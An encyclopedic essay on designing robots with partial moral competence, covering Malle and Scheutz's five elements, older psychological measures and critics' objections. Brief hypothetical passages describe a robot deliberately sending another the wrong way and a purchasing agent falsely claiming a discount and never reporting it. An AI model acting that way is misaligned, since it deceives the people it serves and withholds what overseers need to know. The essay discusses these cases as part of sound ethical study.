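# Moral competence in humans and the design of machines that have part of it

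## What moral competence is

Moral competence is the set of capacities that let someone deal adequately with moral tasks: knowing a community's norms, judging conduct, deciding and acting, and answering to others. Psychologists have long studied it in people. In the 2010s, some psychologists and roboticists also began to treat it as a design problem, asking which of these capacities a robot would need for a given job and how to build them into a machine. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, supplied a framework for this work by dividing moral competence into five elements. They propose to build robots with at least some of these elements, without first settling whether a machine can be a moral agent in the full sense.

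### The morphine case

A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, but the robot needs approval from the supervising doctor, who cannot be reached. Malle (2015), in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, suggests that this situation may pose a genuine dilemma. Another example in the paper is a rescue robot that hears two faint voices in earthquake rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and has to choose which to follow. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) presented both cases to general readers and added a self-driving car whose drunk owner wants to take the wheel because her child urgently needs a hospital.

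The robot at the patient's bedside faces a norm conflict, a situation in which no available action satisfies every norm that applies. A nurse ought to relieve pain but ought not to give a dangerous drug without a doctor's approval. The robot cannot satisfy both norms while the doctor is out of reach.

A locked pump with a dose limit would also refuse the patient, and refusal may well be right. If so, the pump's refusal is good moral performance, which means a morally acceptable output, whatever produces it. But the pump would refuse in the same way if the doctor had approved the dose by telephone a minute earlier. To handle the request well, the robot would have to notice that the pleading raises a moral question and is more than a command to carry out or ignore. It would have to know what the ward expects of a nurse, find out how much morphine the patient has already had and whether anyone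 else can approve more, and choose an action. Afterwards it would have to account for that action to the patient and the doctor.

### Competence, norms and agents

Malle defines a competence as a disposition to deal adequately with certain tasks. One good outcome does not establish a disposition. A nurse who is competent at handling requests for morphine responds to them well across patients and doctors, including ones the nurse has never met.

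A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a community follow, expect of one another and enforce. Malle bases the account of moral competence on norms, describing morality as essentially a system of norms that a community adopts to bring its members' behaviour into line with its interests. Malle therefore sets out to describe the competences that people expect of one another, assuming they will expect at least some of the same from robots, and does not claim to have found the one true moral competence.

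In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) define social robots as any robots that collaborate with, look after or help humans, and propose that all such robots must have moral competence. Taken literally, this definition includes robot vacuum cleaners, but Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, remarks that moral competence would be wasted on one. In 2015, Malle worded the requirement more carefully, asking for a level of competence adequate to the robot's application.

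A full moral agent can act on its own grasp of right and wrong, and others can properly hold it responsible. Earlier writers on machine morality mostly asked whether a robot could be one. Their proposed criteria for agency included embodiment, consciousness, a soul and free will, but Malle objects that many of these raise more conceptual questions than they answer. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz add that the usual notion of a moral agent conflates a capacity to decide and act, a mastery of norms, and whatever it is about an agent that invites other people to judge it. They study these elements separately. This allows for partial moral competence, where an agent has only some of the elements, or has them to a limited degree or in a limited domain.

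### Where the account came from

The account grew out of a project that the US Office of Naval Research funded at Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI). Scheutz led it, with Malle and Selmer Bringsjord of RPI as co-investigators. Malle described three stages of work in an interview with Kevin Stacey, published by Brown in May 2014. The psychologists would first determine how moral competence works in humans, then work with computer scientists on how to implement those mechanisms in a robot's software. Once they had a prototype, they would test whether people trusted the robot's judgments, found its explanations convincing and would leave a loved one in its care. Malle expected the result to be a network of processes for perception, learning, decision and communication, and declined to call it an algorithm. He thought it a grave mistake to look for a single "moral module"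 in the brain or to hope to build one in a machine.

Malle also wanted to join two literatures. Robot ethics asks how people should design, deploy and treat robots. Machine morality asks what moral capacities a robot should have and how engineers could implement them. Both were growing fast. Malle counted 41 academic publications on robots and ethics up to 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 179 from 2010 to 2014. But many authors addressed only one of the two literatures. Malle cites a book by Illah Nourbakhsh that discusses ethical training for roboticists but not whether robots need to be ethical. He also cites a volume by Michael and Susan Anderson that covers the capacities a robot might need for moral decisions but has little on the ethical challenges facing the people who build robots.

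The morphine case shows why the split is awkward. Whether a hospital may leave a robot in charge of a patient at night is a question of robot ethics, but the answer depends heavily on what the robot can do when the patient begs. Malle concluded from this, in the interview with Stacey, that if robots are to interact with humans and make more and more decisions, keeping them amoral "would simply be unethical." His conclusion assumes that robots will be used in such roles, whereas Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thinks it more responsible to keep them out of situations that demand moral competence.

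### The five elements

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied morality to doing the right thing. Malle and Scheutz count moral decision-making as part of moral competence, but they also include what people do before and after a decision and how they respond to other people's decisions.

- A system of norms is a store of the community's standards, organised so that a given setting brings up the ones that apply. The robot nurse needs the norm about pain and the norm about the doctor's approval, and some sense of how the ward ranks them.
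- A moral vocabulary is a stock of words and concepts for norms ("ought", "prohibited"), for violations ("reckless", "culpable") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). With it the robot could hear "you can't just leave me like this" as a reproach.
- Moral judgment, which Malle calls moral cognition and affect, is the ability to detect that something violates a norm and to work out how far somebody is at fault. If the doctor has ignored three calls, that is one thing; if the doctor is in the middle of an emergency operation, it is another.
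- Moral decision and action is the ability to choose what to do in the light of norms, and then to do it. Here the robot gives the morphine, withholds it or finds some third course.
- Moral communication is the ability to express moral judgments to others and to explain, justify or apologise for one's own conduct. The patient is owed a reason, and so is the doctor.

The list took a few years to settle, and most of the changes concerned vocabulary. In the May 2014 interview, Malle named four capacities and tied vocabulary to communication, as the means by which people justify or apologise for what they did. The paper that Malle and Scheutz presented that year also had four components, but it placed moral language with the system of norms. By 2015 vocabulary had become a separate, fifth element. Malle's 2015 paper with Scheutz tentatively arranges the five in layers, with prerequisites at the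 bottom and the elements that build on them above.

In *Learning How to Behave* (2019), Malle and Scheutz kept the five elements but sorted them into two constituents, norms and vocabulary, and three activities, which are judgment, action and communication. They also gave vocabulary a smaller role. In 2015 Malle had held that an agent needs a moral vocabulary to represent norms at all, and to use them in judging and deciding. In 2019 norms were still a prerequisite for all three activities, but vocabulary served mainly communication. This difference matters considerably to engineers, because a robot that cannot talk about morality would have hardly any moral competence on the earlier view, whereas on the later view a robot with few moral words might still judge and act by norms, though it could not explain itself very well.

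Norms are the foundation for the other four elements of moral competence. Malle and Scheutz even suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and as a fit target for blame, once they perceive it to have a system of norms and at least one of the other elements. They offer this as a hypothesis about human observers, not as a claim that such a robot would deserve the treatment.

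### The older sense of the term

In psychology, "moral competence" has an older and narrower meaning, the quality of a person's moral reasoning. It goes back to the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who in 1964 defined it as the capacity to make decisions and judgments based on internal principles and to act on them. Lind (2021), in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires*, describes how Kohlberg measured it. An interviewer told the participant a story whose protagonist must violate a moral principle whatever he decides. In the best-known story, a man considers stealing an expensive drug to save his wife's life. The participant said whether the protagonist had decided rightly, and why. The interviewer then raised counterarguments, and a trained scorer assigned the answers as a whole to one of six stages of moral development.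 The reasons typical of these stages range from avoiding harm to oneself, through respect for law and order, to universal principles of justice.

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz, adopted Kohlberg's definition but came to think that Kohlberg had abandoned it. Later versions of Kohlberg's interview dropped the hard counterarguments and scored each answer against an external standard of what a higher stage looks like. In Lind's view, if competence means judging by one's own principles, a score based on someone else's principles measures something different.

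Lind's own test, first published in 1978, tries to avoid the problem. Participants read two dilemmas, one of them about mercy killing, and rate arguments for and against what the protagonist did. There are 24 arguments, one for each of Kohlberg's six types of moral reason on each side of each dilemma. No rating is right or wrong in itself, and the score depends on the pattern. A participant who approves of the mercy killing will score low if they accept every argument for it, good or bad, and reject every argument against it, because their ratings follow their opinion. They will score high if they rate a principled argument highly whichever side it supports. *Moral competence and the democratic way of living* (Lind, 2011) reports that most people lean towards the first pattern. It also counts the ability to settle conflicts through discussion free of fear, without violence or the exercise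 of power, as part of moral competence.

The morphine case shows clearly how the two senses differ. The Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire in Kohlberg's tradition, includes a similar story. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, a doctor must decide whether to give an overdose of painkiller to a suffering but frail patient. The test records which considerations a reader picks out as important. A reader could do very well on it and still be unable to tell when a patient's complaint is a reproach, or to explain a refusal without cruelty. Malle and Scheutz count those abilities as part of moral competence. Kohlberg's definition does mention action, but an interview about a story can only assess reasoning.

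The two traditions also disagree about the standard for judging moral competence. Malle starts from what a community expects, whereas Lind holds that measuring behaviour against external standards captures only conformity to norms. On Lind's view, a robot nurse that met all its ward's expectations might show no moral competence unless the principles it acted on were in some sense its own. Lind developed his theory for humans and does not explain what would make a principle a machine's own. Malle and Scheutz can start building without answering that question, which is a large part of their account's appeal to engineers.

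André Schmiljun, a philosopher at Humboldt University in Berlin, has compared the two approaches and prefers Lind's. In *Robot Morality*, Schmiljun (2017) read Malle as requiring all five elements for moral competence. Two years later Schmiljun made nearly the opposite complaint, that Malle and Scheutz treat the elements as separable objects that a designer may change or leave out. The later reading is closer to the text, since Malle says that robots may have some competences and lack others. Schmiljun proposes replacing the list with two inseparable aspects of moral behaviour: orientation, which is the principles a person prefers, and competence, which is the ability to apply them consistently as situations change.

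The complaint has some force against anyone who thinks the elements are independent, but in Malle and Scheutz's scheme every other element rests on norms. They also have some evidence that people can have one of those elements without fully having another. Young children, they note, detect many norm violations but still have trouble working norms into their own plans.

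## The argument for building some elements and not a full moral agent

A young child who notices that somebody has broken a rule, but cannot yet plan around the rule, has part of moral competence. Malle thinks that robots could have part of it too, and that designers should aim for this and leave full moral agency aside. The argument takes up little more than a page of Malle's 2015 paper. Its steps, which Malle does not number, are these:

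1. Scholars disagree about what a machine would need in order to be a full moral agent.
2. People expect particular competences of one another, and will expect at least some of them of any robot with which they are willing to form a social relationship.
3. These competences can be separated, and an agent can have one of them to a greater or lesser degree, as children do.
4. Different jobs, such as health care and security, call for different competences.
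5. Designers should therefore aim at the competences that a given job needs.

Malle sees a practical benefit in this approach because designers no longer have to decide whether a robot passes some test for being "fully" a moral agent. They can also adjust its competences as evidence comes in about which robots people accept as partners. But the conclusion only helps a designer decide what to build for a given job. It doesn't settle whether a robot should have the job at all, which is where the most determined critics of moral machines object.

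### Two earlier gradings

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, had already looked for a target between an ordinary machine and a person. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he distinguished four kinds of ethical agent.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
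- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Moor's examples include cash machines that pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn pilots of a collision.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also has the features that people usually attribute to themselves, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts and wishes about things).

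Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents because implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones too ambitious, at least for the time being. Moor expected a robot to decide well in some situations and badly in others, and wanted researchers to gather evidence of its performance in each area. Because people often disagree about what is right, Moor thought that asking a robot to justify its decisions was a more credible test than comparing them with human decisions.

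In *Moral Machines*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen grade technologies, from simple tools to full moral agents, by their autonomy and ethical sensitivity. According to Yale Scientific, autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity reflects the inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. Even the most advanced machines at the time had only "operational morality", in which the designers foresee the situations and settle the responses in advance. At the level above, functional morality, a machine can itself take some moral considerations into account. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) still thought machines that could follow moral principles were a remote prospect.

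The second dimension shows a danger that Moor's single scale leaves out. A machine may have great power and hardly any sensitivity, like a program that can spend thousands of dollars but cannot tell an honest seller from a crook.

Both gradings rank whole machines, whereas the five elements describe which parts of moral competence a machine has and to what degree. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) tried to apply Moor's categories to the "ethical governor", software that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. It checks each proposed use of force against stored constraints drawn from the laws of war. Since it represents rules, it looks like an explicit ethical agent, but it works only on the battlefield and does not seem able to justify its decisions, so Sharkey suggested that "implicit" might fit better. In Malle's terms, the governor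 has norms for one domain, a limited ability to decide by them and almost no moral communication. That description is more useful to an engineer because it identifies the missing part.

In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan repair Moor's scale in another way, by dividing explicit ethical agents into domain-specific and general-purpose ones, with a range of cases in between. They think that engineers could already build a crude domain-specific agent, whether or not anyone should. An example is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane before an unavoidable crash and swerves towards the smaller group to maximise happiness.

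In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues that the "weaker" ethical agents in Moor's classification are not agents at all. Malle's argument, unlike Moor's classification, does not depend on whether these machines count as agents. A machine that Wandmacher would not call an agent could still detect a norm violation or explain a refusal, and those are the abilities Malle proposes to build.

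### How well the premises hold

Scholars disagree about full moral agency. Malle sets the question aside, and Moor also held that robot ethics could progress without an answer to it. The disagreement would matter, though, if one of the contested features turned out to be necessary for doing moral tasks well. Moor doubts that consciousness is necessary, and compares ethics with chess. A chess program has no consciousness, but it plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well.

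Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject that kind of comparison in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They point out that a chess game ends in a win or a loss, while people go on disagreeing about whether a car should drive off a cliff with one passenger to save five people in another car. Nobody can therefore show that a robot is good at ethics in the way that a tournament shows a program is good at chess. Moor's test, in which the robot gives its reasons, is a partial substitute that works better for ordinary cases, where people agree on what counts as a good reason.

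The appeal to people's expectations is weaker than it looks, because people may expect the wrong things. Their expectations are still a sensible starting point for someone who wants people to accept a robot. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish what the public accepts from what is acceptable, and give the example of phone apps that track their users' location. Similarly, a hospital ward might expect its nurses to keep quiet about a surgeon's mistakes. The staff would welcome a robot that met this expectation, but it would endanger patients. Malle does leave room for correction by saying that society should deliberate about the design and use of moral robots, but then the deliberation determines what the robot should do, rather than people's expectations.

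Malle and Scheutz use human cases to support the claim that the competences can be separated. Besides young children, they mention people on the autism spectrum, who can detect norm violations but, by their account, often break conventions in everyday behaviour. An element can also be present to different degrees. For example, recognising that something bad has happened takes less ability than working out how much somebody is to blame for it.

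These cases support only the conclusion that a person can detect violations without acting well, which is what one would expect if action builds on a knowledge of norms. They do not show that any other combination of abilities is possible, or that a machine's abilities would separate in the same way as a person's. Researchers can now test the second possibility in language models. Adults let partly competent children practise under supervision and do not leave a five-year-old in charge of a sick relative. If the comparison with children supports building partly competent robots, it supports building supervised ones first.

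The claim that jobs differ in what they require has more support. Formosa and Ryan note that Arkin's governor, built for war, could not advise a family doctor on how to weigh a patient's privacy against a duty of care. Stenseke argues in a doctoral thesis that developers should work "bottom-up" from the human practice in which the machine will operate, including the non-moral parts of that practice. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will ever have full moral competence but thinks limited systems might work in the parts of public morality that require less moral sensitivity.

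But jobs involve more than their descriptions cover. Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that any everyday decision can become morally charged. Malle likewise argues that human behaviour is too varied for pre-programmed robots to succeed in teaching, medicine or care. If both are right, the list of competences that a care robot needs may grow until it contains all five elements, each to a high degree. The robot would then be almost the full moral agent that designers were supposed to avoid building. The argument for building only some elements is strongest for jobs that an employer can keep within set limits, with a person available to take over when something unexpected happens.

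### Schmiljun's objections

In 2017, André Schmiljun objected mainly that Malle treats moral competence as software that engineers can simply install. Schmiljun likens Malle's account to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. A vending machine that receives a coin enters a new state and ejects a can, and on Schmiljun's reading, a robot that receives the five components enters a state of moral competence in much the same way. Schmiljun finds this too simple because philosophers and scientists have yet to agree on how minds represent anything, and engineers would need to know that before they could build a system of norms.

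Malle's view is close to functionalism. To find out what it would mean for a robot to care about something, Malle proposes studying which behaviours people treat as signs of caring, such as attending to someone or putting their needs first. Yet Malle concedes that psychologists know little about how people acquire and represent norms, and expects robots to learn most of their norms around people rather than have them installed. Engineers also don't always need the theory first. Formosa and Ryan point out that people struggle to write down how to play Go like an expert, but AI systems learned to do it anyway.

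Schmiljun also finds the components inconsistent. Schmiljun takes Malle to believe that robots can act on reasons, yet to worry that they cannot pursue their own goals and serve the community at the same time. This misreads the passage. Malle says that a robot built without selfish desires would have no temptations to resist, so it would need much less self-regulation than a person. But every working robot has goals, such as finishing its round before the battery runs out, and a goal can conflict with a norm even if nobody would call it selfish. A delivery robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp to save thirty seconds, for example, needs something like self-restraint.

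The third objection is that Malle brings in personhood without dealing with it. Schmiljun collects several accounts of what a person is. One philosopher describes a person as someone who leads a self-determined life and makes moral decisions. Harry Frankfurt's account requires that a person can reflect on their own desires and identify with them. Schmiljun concludes that a robot with all five elements would match most of these characteristics, and that people would have to accept it as a person. Malle says only that it may be wrong to deny such robots all moral standing, and that their rights could be limited and vary with their role.

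A robot with only two or three of the five elements does not raise the problem of personhood, although a manufacturer who adds one element per product generation might reach all five without anyone having decided to make a person. A better answer is that even all five elements do not make a robot a person on the accounts Schmiljun cites. A robot could know norms, judge, decide and explain itself without identifying with any desire in Frankfurt's sense. Formosa and Ryan report that one common view bases moral rights on consciousness, intentionality and free will, none of which is on Malle's list.

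In 2019 Schmiljun argued, following Lind, that designers must give a robot moral orientation, meaning the principles it prefers, as well as the competence to apply them. An experiment that Sharkey recounts shows why the distinction matters, because the robot's ability to read the situation stayed the same while its aims changed. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a robot that could tell whether a second robot, standing in for a human, was heading for the right target in a simple game. In one version the first robot warned the second when it was going wrong. In another it raced ahead and kept the second robot from reaching the target, and in a third it deliberately sent the second robot the wrong way.

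Malle and Scheutz can accept this, because their list begins with a system of norms. Schmiljun says that orientation is close to that element and thinks the two theories could be merged. The objection adds a warning about what the element must contain. A robot could store a hospital's norms perfectly and give them no weight when choosing what to do. It needs a ranking of norms that governs its choices, and Lind's idea of a preferred principle expresses that better than "system".

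### Whether robots should have moral capacities at all

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Sharkey (2017) argues against putting robots in roles that call for moral decisions. A robot teacher would have to decide when to punish a child, and a robot carer when to pass on an older person's private information or stop them from doing something risky. She expects robots to make such decisions badly, for two reasons. First, morality in humans and other mammals has a basis in the chemistry of attachment and grows out of care for oneself, which extends to kin and then to others. A robot does not even care about its own body and would feel nothing if somebody took off one of its wheels. Second, as of 2017, she found robots with programmed behaviour in narrow settings but none with a good general understanding of right and wrong.

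She discusses Malle and Scheutz's suggestion that robots might have to grow up among humans to learn their norms. She doubts this would work, but cannot rule it out.

Malle and Scheutz answer the biological argument by saying that feeling other people's pain fails in its purpose if the person who feels it still treats them badly. They think an agent that reduced other people's pain by carefully considering their states would convince most observers that it acted morally. Whether it could judge well without any feeling is partly an empirical question, and there is evidence that people can make some moral judgments with little emotion. Sharkey's second reason is weaker now that language models can discuss moral problems from almost any area of life, although fluent discussion does not establish that a machine would decide well on a hospital ward.

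Sharkey's policy does not depend entirely on either reason, and it has much to recommend it as a default. But it requires somebody to know in advance which situations will demand a moral decision. A patient may beg for morphine from a robot that the hospital bought to fetch and carry. If the robot could recognise the plea as a moral matter and call a nurse, the decision would stay with a human, as Sharkey wants. The robot would need some norms and some ability to detect when they are at stake, and this partial competence would make her policy easier to carry out.

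Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation all day, but its trainers only make it safe and reliable and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to flag a possible heart attack, is also in a morally charged situation, but the operator still decides what to do. They note that engineers have always prevented harm by measures such as putting guards on lawnmowers and keeping chainsaws out of nurseries, and had never before proposed giving a tool moral reasoning. They want people to call safe robots "safe" rather than "moral", because calling a robot moral encourages users to believe that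 it cares about them.

Their distinction is useful, and Malle's argument can accommodate it. Anyone analyzing a job for a machine would also need to ask whether the machine has been given a moral decision or only a task that takes place near one. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), in a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, count as moral agents both machines designed to avoid unethical consequences, which they call implicitly ethical, and machines designed to behave ethically. Formosa and Ryan read the demand for safe robots as a demand to build nothing beyond Moor's implicit ethical agents, and answer that nobody objects to safety but some contexts need more.

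Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give a good example of such a context. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car, which will not start because a breathalyser has detected alcohol. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a moral machine should do. But the breathalyser is purely a safety device, and the woman is trapped because it cannot recognise an exception. A device that could make exceptions would have a different problem, since any drunk driver could tell it the same story. The case does not settle whether to build such a device, but it does show that making a machine "safe" can be the wrong choice.

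Other norms have little to do with safety. A care robot that never drops a patient could still tell the neighbours about the patient's incontinence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins insist that ethics does not reduce to safety, so it is odd to ask designers to stop at safety when a robot will handle requests that are private, unfair or dishonest. In *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, Wallach sees no sharp boundary between safety and ethics, and treats sensitivity to moral considerations in limited contexts as an extension of the engineer's ordinary concern with safe control.

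They also find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need moral competence because nobody can predict them and that this competence will lead the public to trust them. But their own example of a complex machine, the Go program AlphaGo, shows how both can be true. Its designers could predict that it would play well without being able to predict its next move. Moral competence, as a disposition to deal adequately with new cases, would be worth trusting for the same reason, if anyone could demonstrate it to a similar standard.

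### When people would treat a robot as a moral agent

Malle and Scheutz (2015) hypothesize that people will treat a robot as a moral agent once it seems to them to have norms and at least one other element of moral competence. The other element is needed because people can't observe norms directly. A robot reveals that it has norms when it takes them into account in a decision or reacts to someone else's violation.

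As Malle and Scheutz state the hypothesis, norms and vocabulary would be enough, and so would norms and judgment. Vocabulary is therefore not required, although they describe it as a foundation alongside norms. This threshold is low enough that a reception robot that says "I'm sorry, I'm not allowed to tell you that, it would be unfair to the other patients" might already meet it, even if it has only a list of forbidden topics and a few stock phrases, because the hypothesis is about what people perceive.

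If the hypothesis is right, a company that deliberately builds only two elements may find that its customers respond as though it had built five. Sharkey asks for special care with robots that create the illusion of understanding, and the illusion would do harm in this situation. Malle's remedy is for the robot to tell users about its general limitations and the specific problems it faces. This requires moral communication, or something close to it, so even a robot with limited competence may need more of that element than its tasks require.

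Malle and Scheutz did not test the threshold. They cite earlier findings that people readily blame robots, and a study in a child care setting where toddlers came to treat a robot as a peer after a few months. Neither finding separates the effects of the individual elements. A proper test would show people robots that are identical except that one lacks, say, moral communication, and compare how much people blame each for the same act. Malle and Scheutz do not expect all forms of trust to develop together. They suggest that people who saw a robot classify violations well might trust it as a security monitor, but would want more before letting it make decisions on its own.

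### Which elements four machines need

Moor remarks that ethical robots may do "well enough" in a limited set of situations, but designers still have to work out what "enough" is. The answer differs a good deal between a vacuum cleaner, a rescue robot, a care robot and a purchasing agent (a program that buys things for its owner).

| Machine | Norms | Vocabulary | Judgment | Decision and action | Communication |
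|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | Only the limits its makers build in | None | None | No moral decisions | A fault light |
| Rescue robot | Priorities among victims, limits on risk | The terms its team uses | Very little | Choosing whom to reach first | Reporting the choice and the reason |
| Care robot | Many, partly learned on the job | Broad | Detecting violations, some blame judgments | Handling conflicts between wishes and welfare | Refusing, explaining, apologising |
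| Purchasing agent | Spending limits, honesty, privacy | Enough to discuss an order or a complaint | Telling a seller's mistake from fraud | Keeping to norms when a breach would save money | Asking first, reporting afterwards |

A robot vacuum cleaner can trip somebody on the stairs, and if it is connected to the internet, a hacker may get the data it has recorded about the home. Better sensors and better data security deal with these problems. Formosa and Ryan agree with Schmiljun that such machines don't need advanced moral capacities, and add that leaving them out lets people keep using the machines as mere tools with a clear conscience.

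A rescue robot that hears two faint voices in the rubble but has no norms about priority would probably go towards the stronger signal, and so favour whoever could shout loudest. If it had norms but no way to decide between them, it might not move at all. Winfield's group saw a version of this with a robot that was meant to keep other robots, again standing in for humans, from running into a hole. When two of them headed for the hole at once, the robot could not rank them and sometimes dithered. If the rescue robot chooses but does not report its choice, its team may believe that it has checked both places. Hardly anything goes wrong if it cannot form a blame judgment, because someone else can find out later who was responsible for the bad construction.

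The care robot needs every element. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an older person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and ask whether a good robot would fetch it. A robot without norms about a person's right to run their own life might refuse every time, and one without norms about health would never refuse. Without the vocabulary, it would not recognize "you treat me like a child" as a complaint. Poor judgment might lead it to report a visiting nurse for neglect when a road accident had made the nurse late. If it refuses without giving a reason, the person has no way to argue back.

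The care robot's authority should depend on how well it does these things. Malle suggests that robots should perhaps always obey if their moral reasoning is very limited, but not if they can recognise human error and resolve norm conflicts. But competence is not enough for authority. Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose somebody's next meal and the person would still be justified in wanting to choose it, and the same applies to the wine.

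A purchasing agent deals with strangers on one person's behalf and spends real money, although it has no body and looks the least like a moral machine. If its owner asks for the cheapest train ticket, an agent with no norm of honesty may claim a student discount the owner isn't entitled to. Another agent may have the norm, and even state it correctly when asked, but still claim the discount because it gives more weight to the price, like the child who can spot a broken rule but can't use the rule in planning. An agent that can't tell an error from a fraud may publicly accuse a small shop of theft over a parcel that went to the wrong address. If the agent never reports what it has done, the owner may not learn of the false discount until an inspector checks the ticket.

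## Norms and moral vocabulary

All four machines need norms of some kind. To supply them, designers must know what a norm is and how people store and use norms, and they must decide whose norms the machines should learn.

### What separates a norm from a goal, a habit or a convention

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. Queuing is a norm, because people who queue also expect others to do so. Walking upright is not a norm, even though almost everyone does it, because human anatomy makes it the convenient way to move.

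The definition requires people to demand that others follow a norm, but it does not require them to punish violations. A community could have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce with a sanction, so enforcement may be only a readiness to object. An agent can also act in line with a norm without complying with it. For Malle and colleagues, an agent complies only if it knows that others follow the instruction and demand that it be followed, and follows it for that reason. For example, a robot that is quiet in a library only because its motors happen to be quiet does not comply with the library's norm of silence.

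A goal represents a desirable state and motivates whoever has it to bring that state about. In the 2015 paper, Malle argues that a norm also represents what other people do and expect, and that it often calls for something the individual does not want. The best evidence that children grasp norms therefore comes from situations in which they would rather break them. Adults also distinguish norms from desires. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (2021), Malle, Austerweil and colleagues showed people pictures of everyday scenes and asked some of them what they would want to do there and others what they should do. The answers overlapped but were clearly different.

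A convention, such as the colour of a nurse's uniform, also meets the definition of a norm, because the staff follow it and expect it of one another. But a hospital's managers could change the colour, whereas they could not make it acceptable to slap patients. Malle, citing work by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, describes moral norms as stricter than other norms and hard for an authority to revoke. A robot that stored both kinds in the same way might let a supervisor suspend either. To avoid this, it would need to record who, if anyone, may suspend each norm. Sometimes that is the person the norm protects, as when a patient consents to an injection. The formal definitions that Malle's group has proposed have no separate place for this information.

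In 2015 Malle also wondered whether a robot built without selfish desires could manage without norms if its goals already conformed to them. The 2019 paper gives reasons to doubt this. A machine that has learned only which action is "best" cannot tell anyone whether that action is a norm, a habit or a convenience, or recognise that two norms conflict. A robot nurse with the goal of a quiet ward could lower its own volume, but would have no grounds for telling a noisy visitor that people there expect everyone to be quiet.

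### How people learn, store and activate norms

According to *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015), people learn norms flexibly, store them in a structured form, activate them according to context, and update them continuously.

Children hear verdicts on particular acts, such as "that was naughty", but rarely hear abstract rules. Malle thinks they store patterns of normal behaviour and use adults' reactions to work out which patterns matter. They learn general rules later, partly by inference and partly from explicit teaching. Malle, Bello and Scheutz sort the evidence a learner has into four kinds: instructions, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

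Each kind of evidence about norms has gaps. Signs and spoken rules are rare. An observer can learn few prohibitions from behaviour, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. Common behaviour also doesn't always follow a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing is norm-guided. An observer can infer this because queuing takes each person's time and benefits the others. Disapproval does reveal prohibitions, but people express it least in communities that keep their norms well, where designers would most want a robot to learn. Praise is scarce everywhere because people don't praise ordinary compliance such as queuing.

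A machine therefore has to combine evidence from several sources and track its uncertainty. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) proposes a format that gives every norm an interval between 0 and 1. The centre of the interval shows how far the evidence supports the norm, and a wide interval means that there is little evidence. In the paper's example, the norm that people must be quiet in a library has an interval of 0.9 to 1, while the norm that forbids talking there has an interval of 0.3 to 0.6, since people do talk in libraries a little. Evidence from each source, such as a student, a librarian or a sign, can count for a norm, against it or neither way, and is weighted by the source's reliability. A robot that sees one person eating beneath a "no food or drink" sign can give the sign more weight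 than the person's behaviour.

Norms range from the concrete, such as shaking a hand that somebody holds out, to the abstract, such as respecting other people. Malle suspects that people cannot properly connect the two kinds until young adulthood. A machine needs these connections because concrete instructions cannot cover every situation. Suppose a care robot has learned to knock, to lower its voice and to cover a patient after a wash. It can work out that it should not read a patient's letter aloud in the corridor only if it links what it has learned to privacy. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose a network with the most important or widely shared norms at its core and weaker ones around the edge. However, psychologists have yet to establish how the human network is organised, so engineers have no detailed plan to copy.

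Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the role of context with a phone that rings in a library. Its owner whispers "hold on", goes outside and takes the call in a normal voice. Being in the library activates a norm against phone calls and a permission to whisper briefly, and neither applies outside. Machines have often lacked this sensitivity to context. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, complains that Google Assistant does not know that it shouldn't announce the weather to somebody who is asleep, or why.

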